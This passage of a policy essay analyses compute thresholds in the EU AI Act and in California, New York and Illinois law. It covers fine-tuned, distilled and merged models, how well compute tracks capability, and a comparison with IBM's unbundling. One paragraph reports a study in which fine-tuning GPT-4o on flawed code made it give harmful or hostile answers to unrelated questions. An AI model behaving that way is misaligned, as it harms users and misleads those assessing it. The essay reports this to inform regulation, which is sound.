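The EU's higher figure, 10²⁵ operations, is in the Act itself. A company that provides a model above it must evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The lower figure helps companies decide whether they have a general-purpose model. It comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission will enforce the Act. The lower figure is only an indication, so a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech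 is not general-purpose.

The Commission chose 10²³ operations as a typical amount of training compute for a model with about a billion weights, but size and compute are only loosely related among its own reference models. One has 3.8 billion weights and took 7.5 × 10²² operations, which is below that threshold. Another has only 600 million weights but took 1.3 × 10²³, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 3.3 trillion for the first.

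The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes delays to the rules for high-risk systems but no new compute threshold, so the 10²⁵ figure appears to stand. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, which experts and EU governments had requested.

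In the United States, state legislatures have acted first. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53, which the governor signed a year later.

New York briefly had a broader definition. The RAISE Act, as the governor first signed it in December 2025, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing. According to a client alert on JD Supra, it also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, noted that the March 2026 amendments replaced the cost floor and the distillation clause with California's wording. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended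 act as closely tracking SB 53 in many respects.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the same threshold and revenue test, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The three states' laws apply to any developer whose models people there can use, including developers based elsewhere.

Congress could override all three. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft in June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a Senate draft that would also displace state AI laws. Neither appears to have become law by December. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a federal executive order has set up a voluntary scheme for "frontier models" but gives no compute figure and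 leaves the definition to the director of the National Security Agency.

### When a modified model counts as new

In the EU, whether a modified model counts as a new one depends on who modifies it. The European Commission considers a model to begin with the large training run that gives it its general abilities. If the same provider changes it afterwards, before or after release, it remains the same model. The Commission settled this only in the final text. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison with the draft by the law firm Orrick, notes that the compute threshold for creating a new model now applies only to firms other than the original provider.

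This means a developer can't shed its duties by giving a fine-tuned version a new name, but it may encourage developers to present new models as updates to old ones. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act, and the Commission applies that grace period to a model's whole life. A company that keeps improving an old model therefore gets longer to comply than one that trains a replacement.

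Another firm that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indicator of such a change. It chose a fraction because the same fine-tuning takes more computation on a larger model. Training on 20 billion tokens, for example, takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations if the model has 10 billion weights and 1.2 × 10²³ if it has a trillion. A fixed threshold between those figures would have made a firm fine-tuning the larger model a provider, but not a firm doing the same fine-tuning on the smaller one.

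The one-third threshold is deliberately high. A Commission spokesperson said in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that many European businesses modify existing models and shouldn't have to meet every obligation because of a small change. According to the guidelines, few modifications may currently reach the threshold.

A firm that exceeds the threshold usually has to document only its modification and the data it used. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the firm takes on the full set of safety duties.

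It can be unclear who has modified a model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a closed model. The customer uploads examples, and the developer's computers adjust the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and considers control of the weights an important factor. A customer who never holds the weights may therefore not count as the modifier.

SB 1047 used a fixed number instead of a fraction. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on the duties for it. Anything less would have produced a "derivative", which the original developer's safety duties also covered. This made it clear who was responsible, but it alarmed companies that publish their weights, because they would have had to guard against changes made by strangers.

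SB 53 has no separate test for modified models. It counts training compute from the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score.) Developers must also publish a new report when they release a substantially modified version of a frontier model, though the law sets no figure for "substantially". Illinois uses a similar trigger, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

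### Three firms and one model

Suppose Firm A trains a base model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes the weights. Firm B trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes the result. Firm C does the same to Firm B's version. All three offer their versions in Europe and California.

| Stage | Running total | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trains the base | 9 × 10²⁵ | A has systemic-risk duties | Not a frontier model |
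| B modifies it | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | B is not a provider, if it can work out A's total | A frontier model, but B's duties are unclear |
| C modifies B's version | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | C is not a provider, on the same condition | Same as for B |

In Europe, the threshold is a third of the base, or 3 × 10²⁵, and Firm B stays below it. The guidelines don't specify whether Firm C should compare its work with Firm A's model or with Firm B's, but Firm C is below the threshold either way, since a third of Firm B's total is about 3.7 × 10²⁵. Together the two firms have added 44% to the base without either becoming a provider, whereas a single firm doing all the work would have exceeded the threshold.

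Firm B's modification alone used twice the compute at which a new model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. A start-up that trained a model from scratch with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations would have to evaluate it, report incidents and secure the weights. Under the one-third test, Firm B has none of those duties, even though it used nearly twice as much compute to improve a far stronger model.

The result reverses if Firm B can't find out or estimate Firm A's total. The Commission then uses the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ instead, a third of which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Firm B's modification is six times that, so Firm B becomes a provider with the full set of duties. Firm A can relieve Firm B of those duties by publishing its total, which gives modifiers a reason to ask for it.

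Firm A remains responsible for the base model. The Commission justified the one-third test partly by arguing that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that Firm A should allow for smaller modifications in its own assessment. That is reasonable for a single round of fine-tuning, but demanding when Firm C is modifying a version that Firm A has never seen. The Commission could still decide that Firm B or Firm C is a provider, because the one-third test is only an indicator and the decision depends on how much the model changed.

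In California, Firm A has no duties for the base model, which falls short of 10²⁶ operations. Firm B takes the total past that threshold, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the count as cumulative, so Firm B's version is a frontier model. But most of the law's duties fall on a "frontier developer", which the statute defines as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, at least the threshold amount of computing power to train it.

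On one reading, the operations Firm B inherited count toward its total. The counting rule refers to modifications that a developer makes to a "preceding foundation model" but does not require the developer to have made that model. On this reading, Firms B and C are both frontier developers.

The other reading counts only the compute each firm itself used. Firms B and C each ran 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The state would then have a frontier model with no frontier developer. This reading fits the words "has used" better, but it is hard to believe that the legislature wanted that result. New York and Illinois borrowed California's definitions, so they probably have the same problem.

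Even on the stricter reading, a small firm would not have to meet the main requirement, to publish and follow a safety framework, because that applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish reports on new models and report serious incidents.

SB 1047 would apparently have covered none of the three versions, since its fine-tuning threshold applied only to models that were already covered. If training the base model had taken 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, however, Firm A's duties would have extended to both later versions, each of which used less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

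A longer chain of firms could add more compute without any of them reaching the European threshold of one third. If each firm adds just under a third of the total it receives, and the comparison is always with the previous version, the total grows by a factor of nearly 4/3 each time and reaches about 2.4 times the original after three firms. Independent firms that build on one another's work in this way are a case of omission. A company that divided its own project among subsidiaries to get the same result would be using redesign, and the Commission might well treat the subsidiaries as acting on its behalf.

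### What goes into the total

The EU rules also give more detail than SB 53 on how to count compute. The annex to the EU guidelines goes through many kinds of computation, while SB 53 has only the one sentence on later modifications.

| Computation | Counts towards the EU's 10²⁵? | Counts towards SB 53's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
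| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating data that is publicly available | No | Not mentioned |
| Training models that are later merged | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments and safety tests | No | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | No | Not mentioned |
| Answering users' questions | No | Not mentioned |

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For example, if a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data (training examples written by another model) and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. But if an experiment in generating data fails and the developer discards the results, none of its compute counts, because the experiment added to the staff's knowledge but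 not to the model's capabilities.

The same reasoning should apply to discarded training runs, which the annex doesn't discuss directly. Suppose a run goes wrong at its halfway point and the developer restarts it from a copy saved at 40%. The compute used for the first 40% counts because it shaped the final weights, but the compute used for the next 10% presumably doesn't, since it had no effect on them.

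Computation is harder to count for reinforcement learning because much of it goes into generating attempts. If a model with 70 billion weights makes 64 attempts at each of a million problems, writing 10,000 tokens each time, generating the attempts takes about 9 × 10²² operations, at two per weight for each token. Training on a quarter of the attempts, at six operations per weight for each token, adds about 6.7 × 10²². Generation therefore accounts for more than half the total. The Commission would presumably include it, as it does for synthetic data. A Californian developer could argue that only the operations spent training on the attempts count, although the statute mentions reinforcement learning by name.

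For **merged models**, the Commission counts the compute used to train both original models as well as the merge itself, though averaging two models with 100 billion weights each takes a fraction of a second on one modern chip. The originals usually share a base model, so the total depends on whether the base is counted once or twice. Suppose two firms each use 10²⁴ operations to fine-tune a base model trained with 5 × 10²⁴, and someone averages the results. The total is 7 × 10²⁴ if the base is counted once, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ if it is counted twice, which is above. The annex doesn't cover this case, but counting the same operations twice would make little sense.

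Distillation is the largest gap. Suppose a company owns a teacher model with 500 billion weights that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It uses the teacher to generate a trillion tokens of worked answers, then trains a student model with 10 billion weights on them.

- Training the teacher took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which don't count.
- Writing the answers takes about 10²⁴ operations. They count if the company keeps the answers private.
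- Training the student takes 6 × 10²² operations, which count.

The student model's total is about 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold. If the company publishes the answers, the total falls to 6 × 10²². For the lower threshold of 10²³, the Commission counts only operations that directly update the weights, so the student is below that threshold whether or not the answers are published. It may still be a general-purpose model if it has wide-ranging abilities, because the Act's definition takes priority over that threshold.

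A rule could reasonably leave out the teacher's training, because a small student usually can't do everything its teacher can, and counting the teacher in full would put every tiny student of a large model over the threshold. New York's original clause was a sensible compromise, since it covered distilled models only above a cost of $5 million, but it would not have covered this student. Generating the teacher's answers and training the student on them would cost about $1.5 million, assuming an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed.

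None of these laws counts computation at the time of use. The EU's figure covers work to improve a model "prior to deployment". A model with 100 billion weights needs about 10¹⁴ operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 10¹⁶ operations and often gives a better answer, but its training compute stays the same.

The count is approximate even when the categories are clear. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin, so a provider that reports 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith may have used 10²⁵. Unlike the American chip rule, the Commission's method also counts every operation equally, regardless of the bit length of the numbers.

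### How well compute tracks capability

Training compute predicts capability fairly well when developers use similar methods and data. Meta's Llama 3.1 models are a useful example because Meta trained all three sizes on about the same amount of text. The next table compares their scores with that of DeepSeek's V3, released five months later, on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Random guessing would score 25%.

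| Model | Training compute (operations) | GPQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 × 10²³ | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 × 10²⁴ | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 59% |

V3 beat the largest Llama on one test with less than a tenth of the training compute, partly because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Yet the EU presumes that the largest Llama poses systemic risk, but not that V3 does. The scores come from the developers' own reports, and one test is a narrow measure of capability, but a tenfold difference in compute is too large to attribute to noise.

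A stronger model can also take less compute to train than a weaker one from the same company. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, although GPT-5 was the stronger model. OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model.

The evidence on small modifications is more troubling for the one-third test. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by applying fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to V3's base model. It reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that this took 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of the about 2.8 million used for V3. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, V3 scored 39% and R1 scored 80%. If another firm had made R1 from V3's published weights, its compute would have been far below the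 one-third threshold.

A much smaller change can also have a large effect. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion weights on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning written by a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly three millionths of the around 3.5 × 10²⁴ used to train the original model. The score on the same contest rose from 27% to 50%, then to 57% when the researchers made the model keep reasoning whenever it would have stopped, which added no training compute. The contest has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to seven more correct answers and then another two.

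One reply is that such training mostly brings out abilities the base model already had, so a careful assessment of the base should have allowed for them. That is probably true of much of the gain in mathematics, but it is less convincing for a change in how a model behaves. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The new version gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, which few people assessing GPT-4o would have predicted. The original never gave such answers to those questions.

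Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has also been falling, by about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later. These figures measure the cost of running a model, not training it, so they can't directly show how fast a training threshold goes out of date.

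An earlier and more relevant Epoch study, by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a developer could match a 2023 model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 4.4 × 10²³ operations three years later.

Over time, a fixed threshold therefore misses models as capable as those it first covered, because developers learn to make them with less compute. It also covers more models that are no longer near the frontier, because better chips let more developers afford to exceed it. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months. Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

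### Compute as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds accept that compute is a crude measure. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that governments should use it as an initial filter to decide which models to examine more closely, not which precautions each one needs. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one at present.

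The main advantage of a compute threshold is that regulators can apply it before a model is finished. A developer has to reserve thousands of chips before a large training run, so it knows roughly how much compute the model will take before anyone can test the model. The EU therefore requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that they will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, even if training hasn't finished. A threshold based on test scores couldn't be applied that early, and developers might be tempted to hold their models' scores down. Compute is also easy to check, and most companies can tell at once that they are far below the threshold.

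Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Later evidence has mostly supported her. But her objection is stronger against a threshold that settles a model's status than against one that only starts an inquiry, and the European and American laws differ on this point.

In Europe, a provider whose model exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold can try to show that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, a standard that moves as models improve. It can't rely on the safeguards it has added. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The panel was appointed only in June 2026 and was still deciding the scope of its first work at its November meeting, according to the European Commission's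 *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Even so, the Commission already has the power to deal with a strong distilled model or a model like R1.

California has no second stage. A developer can't get a model above 10²⁶ operations exempted by arguing that it is harmless, and state officials can't add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubts that any regulator could keep such triggers up to date, and prefers to regulate the large companies that develop the models.

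The simpler American approach lets a company know its position without waiting for an official's judgment. It can cover a model that turns out to be harmless, but publishing a safety framework is a fairly light duty. The more serious weakness is that a distilled model, or one like R1 that gains most of its ability from a small amount of further training, can stay below 10²⁶ however capable it becomes, and the state can't bring it under the law without changing the statute.

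## Whether the IBM case is a good guide to AI rules

Chip makers have already redesigned products to stay outside AI rules, and compute thresholds can miss very capable models. IBM's microcode looks like an early example of the same problem, so it is tempting to predict from it that AI definitions will fail too. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. IBM moved code out of the category it charged for separately by calling the code hardware.
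2. This worked because the category had no purpose attached to it and IBM did the classifying.
3. AI rules rely on categories with the same two weaknesses.
4. AI developers have the means and the incentive to exploit them.

The conclusion is that companies will avoid AI definitions in the same way.

The analogy with IBM would not prove its conclusion even if every premise were true, because one case can show that something is possible but not how often it happens. The premises about IBM are also weaker than they appear.

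### What IBM's label did

IBM called the System/38's low-level code microcode, but it had never charged for that code separately, so it didn't move the code out of a priced category. In 1969 IBM had left its main operating systems unpriced without calling them hardware. At most, it kept some new code out of the category of priced software, which was growing by 1978, when IBM had begun to charge for operating systems.

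The evidence that IBM did this on purpose comes mainly from one book, published nearly twenty years later. Glenn Henry gave another small clue in his interview with the Computer History Museum, when he said his team had divided the operating system into CPF and a lower part "which we called VRM, virtual resource machine, or something like that". If the engineers had their own name for the lower part, someone may have chosen "microcode" for outsiders. But Henry was unsure of the name, and he may have confused it with the Virtual Resource Manager, a layer in a workstation he worked on later.

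A defender of the argument can fairly reply that if a label can keep code out of a category, the category is weak whatever the motive for the label. But a defender who says this gives up the claim that IBM exploited the weakness deliberately, and that claim is what makes the case look like a warning about AI developers.

The dispute over the 3090 mainframe is better evidence of deliberate classification, although in that case IBM wanted its code to count as software. IBM argued in U.S. District Court that the 1956 consent decree did not cover copyrighted software, but the judge looked at how IBM's prices affected anyone who wanted to split a machine, and that evidence would have been the same whatever the code was called.

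### A line with no rule behind it

In 1969, IBM itself decided which products to price separately; no statute, regulator or court specified them. Because the price list was its own, IBM could change it but not evade it. The biggest difference from AI rules is that governments write those rules and can enforce them.

The best reply is that IBM still faced outside pressure. Under the law on tying, a court might have asked whether a computer and its operating system were separate products. Showalter and Edelson list many private suits from these years. Telex, which accused IBM of monopolising the equipment that customers attached to its computers, won $259.5 million in 1973, but an appeals court overturned the award in 1975. Symbolic Control sued in 1971 over bundled software for commercial machining, and its case lasted about a decade. Suits like these gave IBM's lawyers good reason to want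 low-level code to look like part of the machine.

A tying case depends largely on how the seller's conduct affects buyers and competitors, so no label could have guaranteed IBM a win. In contrast, a chip maker that stays below every numerical limit in the export rule knows that the rule doesn't cover its chip, at least until the government changes the rule. Staying just under a threshold is therefore probably worth more to a chip maker than the label "microcode" was to IBM.

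The label probably also did not determine which parts of an IBM system competitors could replace. Hesh Wiener wrote in Tech Monitor that IBM in practice made mainframe microcode part of the hardware by keeping its internal design secret. Unbundling, by contrast, opened up the products IBM priced separately. Showalter and Edelson explain that IBM's teams needed consistent, well-documented interfaces to make those products work together, and that other companies could then build on the same interfaces. Competitors could replace the parts that had published interfaces, regardless of what IBM called the rest.

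This point about interfaces applies to AI better than the point about labels. A developer that offers a model only through an online service keeps customers from copying or altering the weights, whether the law calls the weights software, technology or something else.

### Numbers instead of names

A company can't change a chip's processing performance or the number of operations in a training run by renaming the chip or the run. Governments have based their main AI rules on numbers like these, so companies are more likely to redesign a product than to relabel it. The third premise, that AI rules have the same weaknesses as IBM's categories, is therefore wrong, though the rules do have related weaknesses.

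| | Who drew the line? | Who applies it first? | Likeliest ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's free system software | IBM | IBM | None needed, since IBM could move the line |
| US chip rule | Government | Chip maker or exporter | Redesigning the chip; selling it as a games card |
| US remote-access rule | Government | Exporter or data centre owner | Separating sites; describing the work as a recommender system |
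| EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations | EU lawmakers | The model's provider | Distillation; efficient further training |
| California threshold of 10²⁶ operations | State legislature | The developer | The same, or dividing training among firms |

A number, like a name, can be a poor guide to a rule's purpose. If processing performance measured danger exactly, a chip 1.3% below the threshold would be only about 1.3% less dangerous than one on it, and the shortfall would hardly matter. Redesigning a product to avoid a rule does the most harm when the product loses only what the rule measures and keeps something else that matters. Nvidia's H20 caused trouble because the threshold ignored its fast memory.

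Companies also still do much of the classifying, because they usually make the first calculation. The EU lets a provider estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Training a model on 10,000 H100s for 30 days takes about 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations if the chips average 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is just over the EU's threshold. If they average 35%, the total is about 9.0 × 10²⁴, which is under it. An inspector who counted every chip would still need the developer's own records to tell whether the model was over the threshold.

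Belfield (2023), in *Compute and Antitrust*, argues that regulators can measure compute more easily than data or talent because it consists of physical equipment that is usually bulky. This is true of the chips in a building, but less true of the operations they perform, which the thresholds for models are based on.

Companies can still relabel a product where a rule depends on what the product is for, as with the exclusion for gaming graphics cards and the exemption for recommender systems. These provisions most resemble IBM's classifications, because officials have to rely partly on a company's own description of its product.

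### What it costs to be caught

Publicity, audits and penalties could all discourage companies from exploiting these weaknesses. IBM's 1969 unbundling is good evidence that penalties can work, since fear of triple damages helped persuade the company to change its prices before any court ordered it to. American export law has serious penalties too. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, and civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction.

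These measures deter lying much more than redesign, because a penalty can't deter a company from selling a product that the rule doesn't cover. Nvidia's openness about its A800 chip did the company no harm because the chip complied with the rule, and an audit would only have confirmed that.

Penalties can also be small compared with a developer's revenue. California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For the smallest of those developers, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

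The fourth premise has a different problem, which is that the incentive to escape varies greatly from rule to rule. Nvidia designed special chips for the Chinese market because access to it was worth billions of dollars a year. The duties under SB 53 are much lighter, and few companies would weaken a leading model or rearrange its training to avoid them.

The record so far fits this difference. The chip rules have produced several well-documented redesigns, while most ways around the model thresholds are still hypothetical. Distilled models often stay below the thresholds, but developers have good reason to make them anyway because small models are cheap to run, so they are a case of omission. It would be unfair to treat every small, capable model as an attempt to avoid regulation.

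### When the aim is safety

The government's case against IBM was about competition, but AI rules are mostly about safety or national security, so a wrong classification does a different kind of harm.

When IBM bundled its time-sharing program TSO, Applied Data Research (ADR) knew it was losing sales, had a reason to sue, and settled for money. If a safety rule fails to cover a dangerous model, the victims may be people who have never dealt with its developer, and money may not repair the damage.

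Misclassification is also less likely to be noticed under an AI safety rule than it was in IBM's case. Companies such as ADR, Telex and Allen-Myland watched IBM closely because its decisions cost them money. An AI company loses little when a competitor skips a safety report, and under SB 53 only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The IBM case may therefore overstate how easily misclassification under an AI safety rule would be discovered and corrected.

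On the other hand, the difference in aims gives lawmakers a reason to define some AI categories broadly. An overbroad rule against tying can split up products that work better together, as Sidak feared with Windows and its browser. If a disclosure rule covers a harmless model, its developer mostly has to write unnecessary documents. The case for breadth is weaker for chip rules, which cost more when they cover too much because they block or delay legitimate sales.

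### What other writers take from this history

Writers who apply IBM's history to AI mostly draw lessons about market power, not about definitions. Fortune (2023) reported that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, saw the antitrust actions of that period as a model for handling AI. Those actions had forced large technology companies to disclose closely guarded information about how their products worked, and Khan cited IBM as one example.

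A commentary from the think tank Brookings similarly lists IBM's unbundling among the antitrust actions that prepared the way for the internet. The term "antitrust action" fits the 1956 consent decree that opened AT&T's patents, which is also on the list, better than it fits IBM's unbundling, a pricing decision that no court ordered.

Showalter and Edelson make the most detailed comparison, arguing that dominant companies invent important technologies but hold them back to protect their existing business. After the System/360 made IBM's older machines obsolete, the company's president, Thomas Watson Jr., adopted a policy of never again announcing a technology that would take up more than 25% of production. In their account, Google developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but didn't release a chatbot until OpenAI's ChatGPT forced it to.

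This comparison may be right about innovation, but it supports antitrust enforcement less than they suggest. In their own AI example, a competitor's product, not a lawsuit, changed Google's behaviour. That is closer to Langlois's argument in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust* that competition from new products did more than famous antitrust cases to open up new technology. Langlois argues, for instance, that antitrust contributed little to AT&T's wide licensing of the transistor, which is usually credited to a government suit. If the same is true of IBM, the case for using antitrust against AI companies is weaker, but the argument about definitions is hardly affected.

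In *On AI's 70th Birthday, A Warning About Excessive Regulation*, Jamison (2026) uses the 1956 decrees against IBM and AT&T to illustrate the limits of regulators' foresight. He writes that officials were concerned with tabulating machines and telephones and didn't see that computing and communications would converge. He admits that nobody can know whether the decrees slowed AI down.

Officials have limited foresight, but IBM's decree is a poor example of the harm this causes. The decree also covered electronic computers, and its ban on IBM controlling alterations still worked in 1990 against a method its drafters had not foreseen.

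Belfield comes closest to saying that the cases are too different to compare. He calls the present era of computing "distinct" from the IBM mainframe cases of the 1970s, but doesn't argue the point at length. He mainly complains that competition authorities have paid too little attention to compute, even though only one company makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. His point about measurement identifies a real difference, since IBM's task force had no unit for deciding how essential a program was.

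### A closer precedent in telecommunications

The history of telecommunications is probably a better guide to AI definitions than IBM's, because the government wrote the telecommunications categories. *Governing the AI transition*, a Brookings (2026) commentary marking the thirtieth anniversary of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, notes that American law had regulated telephone, broadcasting and cable companies separately. Those distinctions began to break down when digital technology let each kind of network carry the others' services. The commentary concludes that technology now changes too fast for lawmakers to define its details, so they should regulate how its owners behave.

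Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, also borrow from the regulation of networks and utilities, but they argue that the AI industry's layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications) are stable enough to regulate now. One of their proposals is to restrict companies from operating in more than one layer.

The same few kinds of company may well dominate for years. But a rule that separates layers has to specify where each one ends, which is why the System/38 was hard to classify. Taalas's HC1 has a model built into its circuits, so it belongs to both the chip layer and the model layer.

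The 1996 Act also created a classification problem, because it puts heavier duties on a "telecommunications service" than on an "information service", and broadband internet access has features of both. Broadband's classification has changed much more often than the service itself has. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classified cable broadband as an information service in 2002. It reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, reversed that decision in 2017, and restored it in 2024, but a federal appeals court rejected the 2024 change in January 2025.

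In this case the regulator did the relabelling, usually after a change of president. The argument from IBM is based on the assumption that a company will be the one to exploit a vague category, so it leaves out this possibility. An AI company's legal position could also change if new officials interpret the same words differently.

### The argument that survives

A more defensible version of the argument needs no claim about IBM's motives:

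1. AI rules identify products by numbers or descriptions that only roughly match what the rules are meant to control.
2. The maker of a product with many layers controls many of the features that decide whether a rule covers it.
3. When being covered is expensive, makers use that control, mostly through lawful redesign.
4. New engineering methods put other products outside the rule without anyone intending it.

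A fixed AI definition will therefore miss more and more of the products its drafters would have wanted to cover, unless someone has the power to revise it or look beyond it.

IBM's history mainly supports the point about control. IBM's choice of instruction set made database code essential to the System/38, and AI companies make comparable choices when they divide work among chips, data centres and training runs. The evidence for redesign comes from Nvidia's chips and from tobacco, and the best examples of new methods are distillation and models such as DeepSeek's R1. These examples support much the same conclusion without relying on IBM's use of the word "microcode".

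This conclusion is weaker than the original, because a definition can still do some good even if companies partly avoid it. The H20, for example, was a far weaker training chip than the H100.

The EU and California will provide a rough test of this argument, because only the European Commission can extend its rules to a model below the threshold without new legislation. If the argument is right, California's law should miss a growing share of the most capable models over the next few years, and the EU's law should miss fewer. If the EU's law does no better, the most likely explanation is that the Commission seldom used this power.

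## Alternatives to defining the product

Lawmakers who expect a fixed definition to miss more products over time can write the rule in other ways. They can define products by function instead of form, forbid deliberate avoidance, let an agency change the threshold, or have each product tested directly. They can also put the duties on the company and rely much less on defining what it makes.

### Defining a product by what it does

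A functional definition describes what a product can do without specifying how the maker builds or packages it. American copyright law, which defines a program by what its instructions do in a computer, treated IBM's 3090 microcode this way. The EU AI Act also defines general-purpose models by function. Its definition, which Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) quotes in full, applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market".

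Defining a model by its abilities works well against relabelling, because a new name or file format leaves those abilities unchanged. It also works against redesigns that change only the form, such as compressing the weights. It prevents some omissions too, since drafters don't have to foresee a format to cover it. A developer can escape the definition by removing enough abilities, but the model is then less general.

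The Act's definition is vague. It requires a model to perform a wide range of tasks but doesn't specify how many, so a company selling a model that transcribes speech, translates it and writes summaries can't tell whether three are enough. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the definition drew heavy criticism when it appeared. The European Commission's guideline of 10²³ operations helps, but its *General FAQ* allows exceptions above and below that number, so a company near the threshold can't rely on it.

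### Forbidding avoidance

An anti-avoidance clause keeps the existing definition but bars companies from taking steps just to get outside it. The best template for AI thresholds is probably in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on very large online platforms. A company may not split a service, by contract or technical means, to get below a threshold such as 45 million monthly users in the EU, and if it tries, the Commission can still apply the duties. A similar clause would cover a developer that divides one training project among subsidiaries so that none meets the one-third test for modified models.

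The AI Act has a narrower provision of this kind. It covers providers outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU, partly to prevent circumvention, according to the Act's explanatory text. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, suggests that this could cover a company that runs a research system abroad and sends the results to its European staff.

Anti-evasion clauses are good at catching relabelling and artificial splitting, but most redesign is harder to catch. The American export regulations already forbid any action intended to evade them. Nvidia openly designed the A800 to pass the government's test, and BIS responded by rewriting the test rather than accusing Nvidia of evasion. That was fair, because publishing a threshold implies that companies may sell whatever falls below it. If staying below it could still be an offence, the threshold would lose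 most of its value to honest companies.

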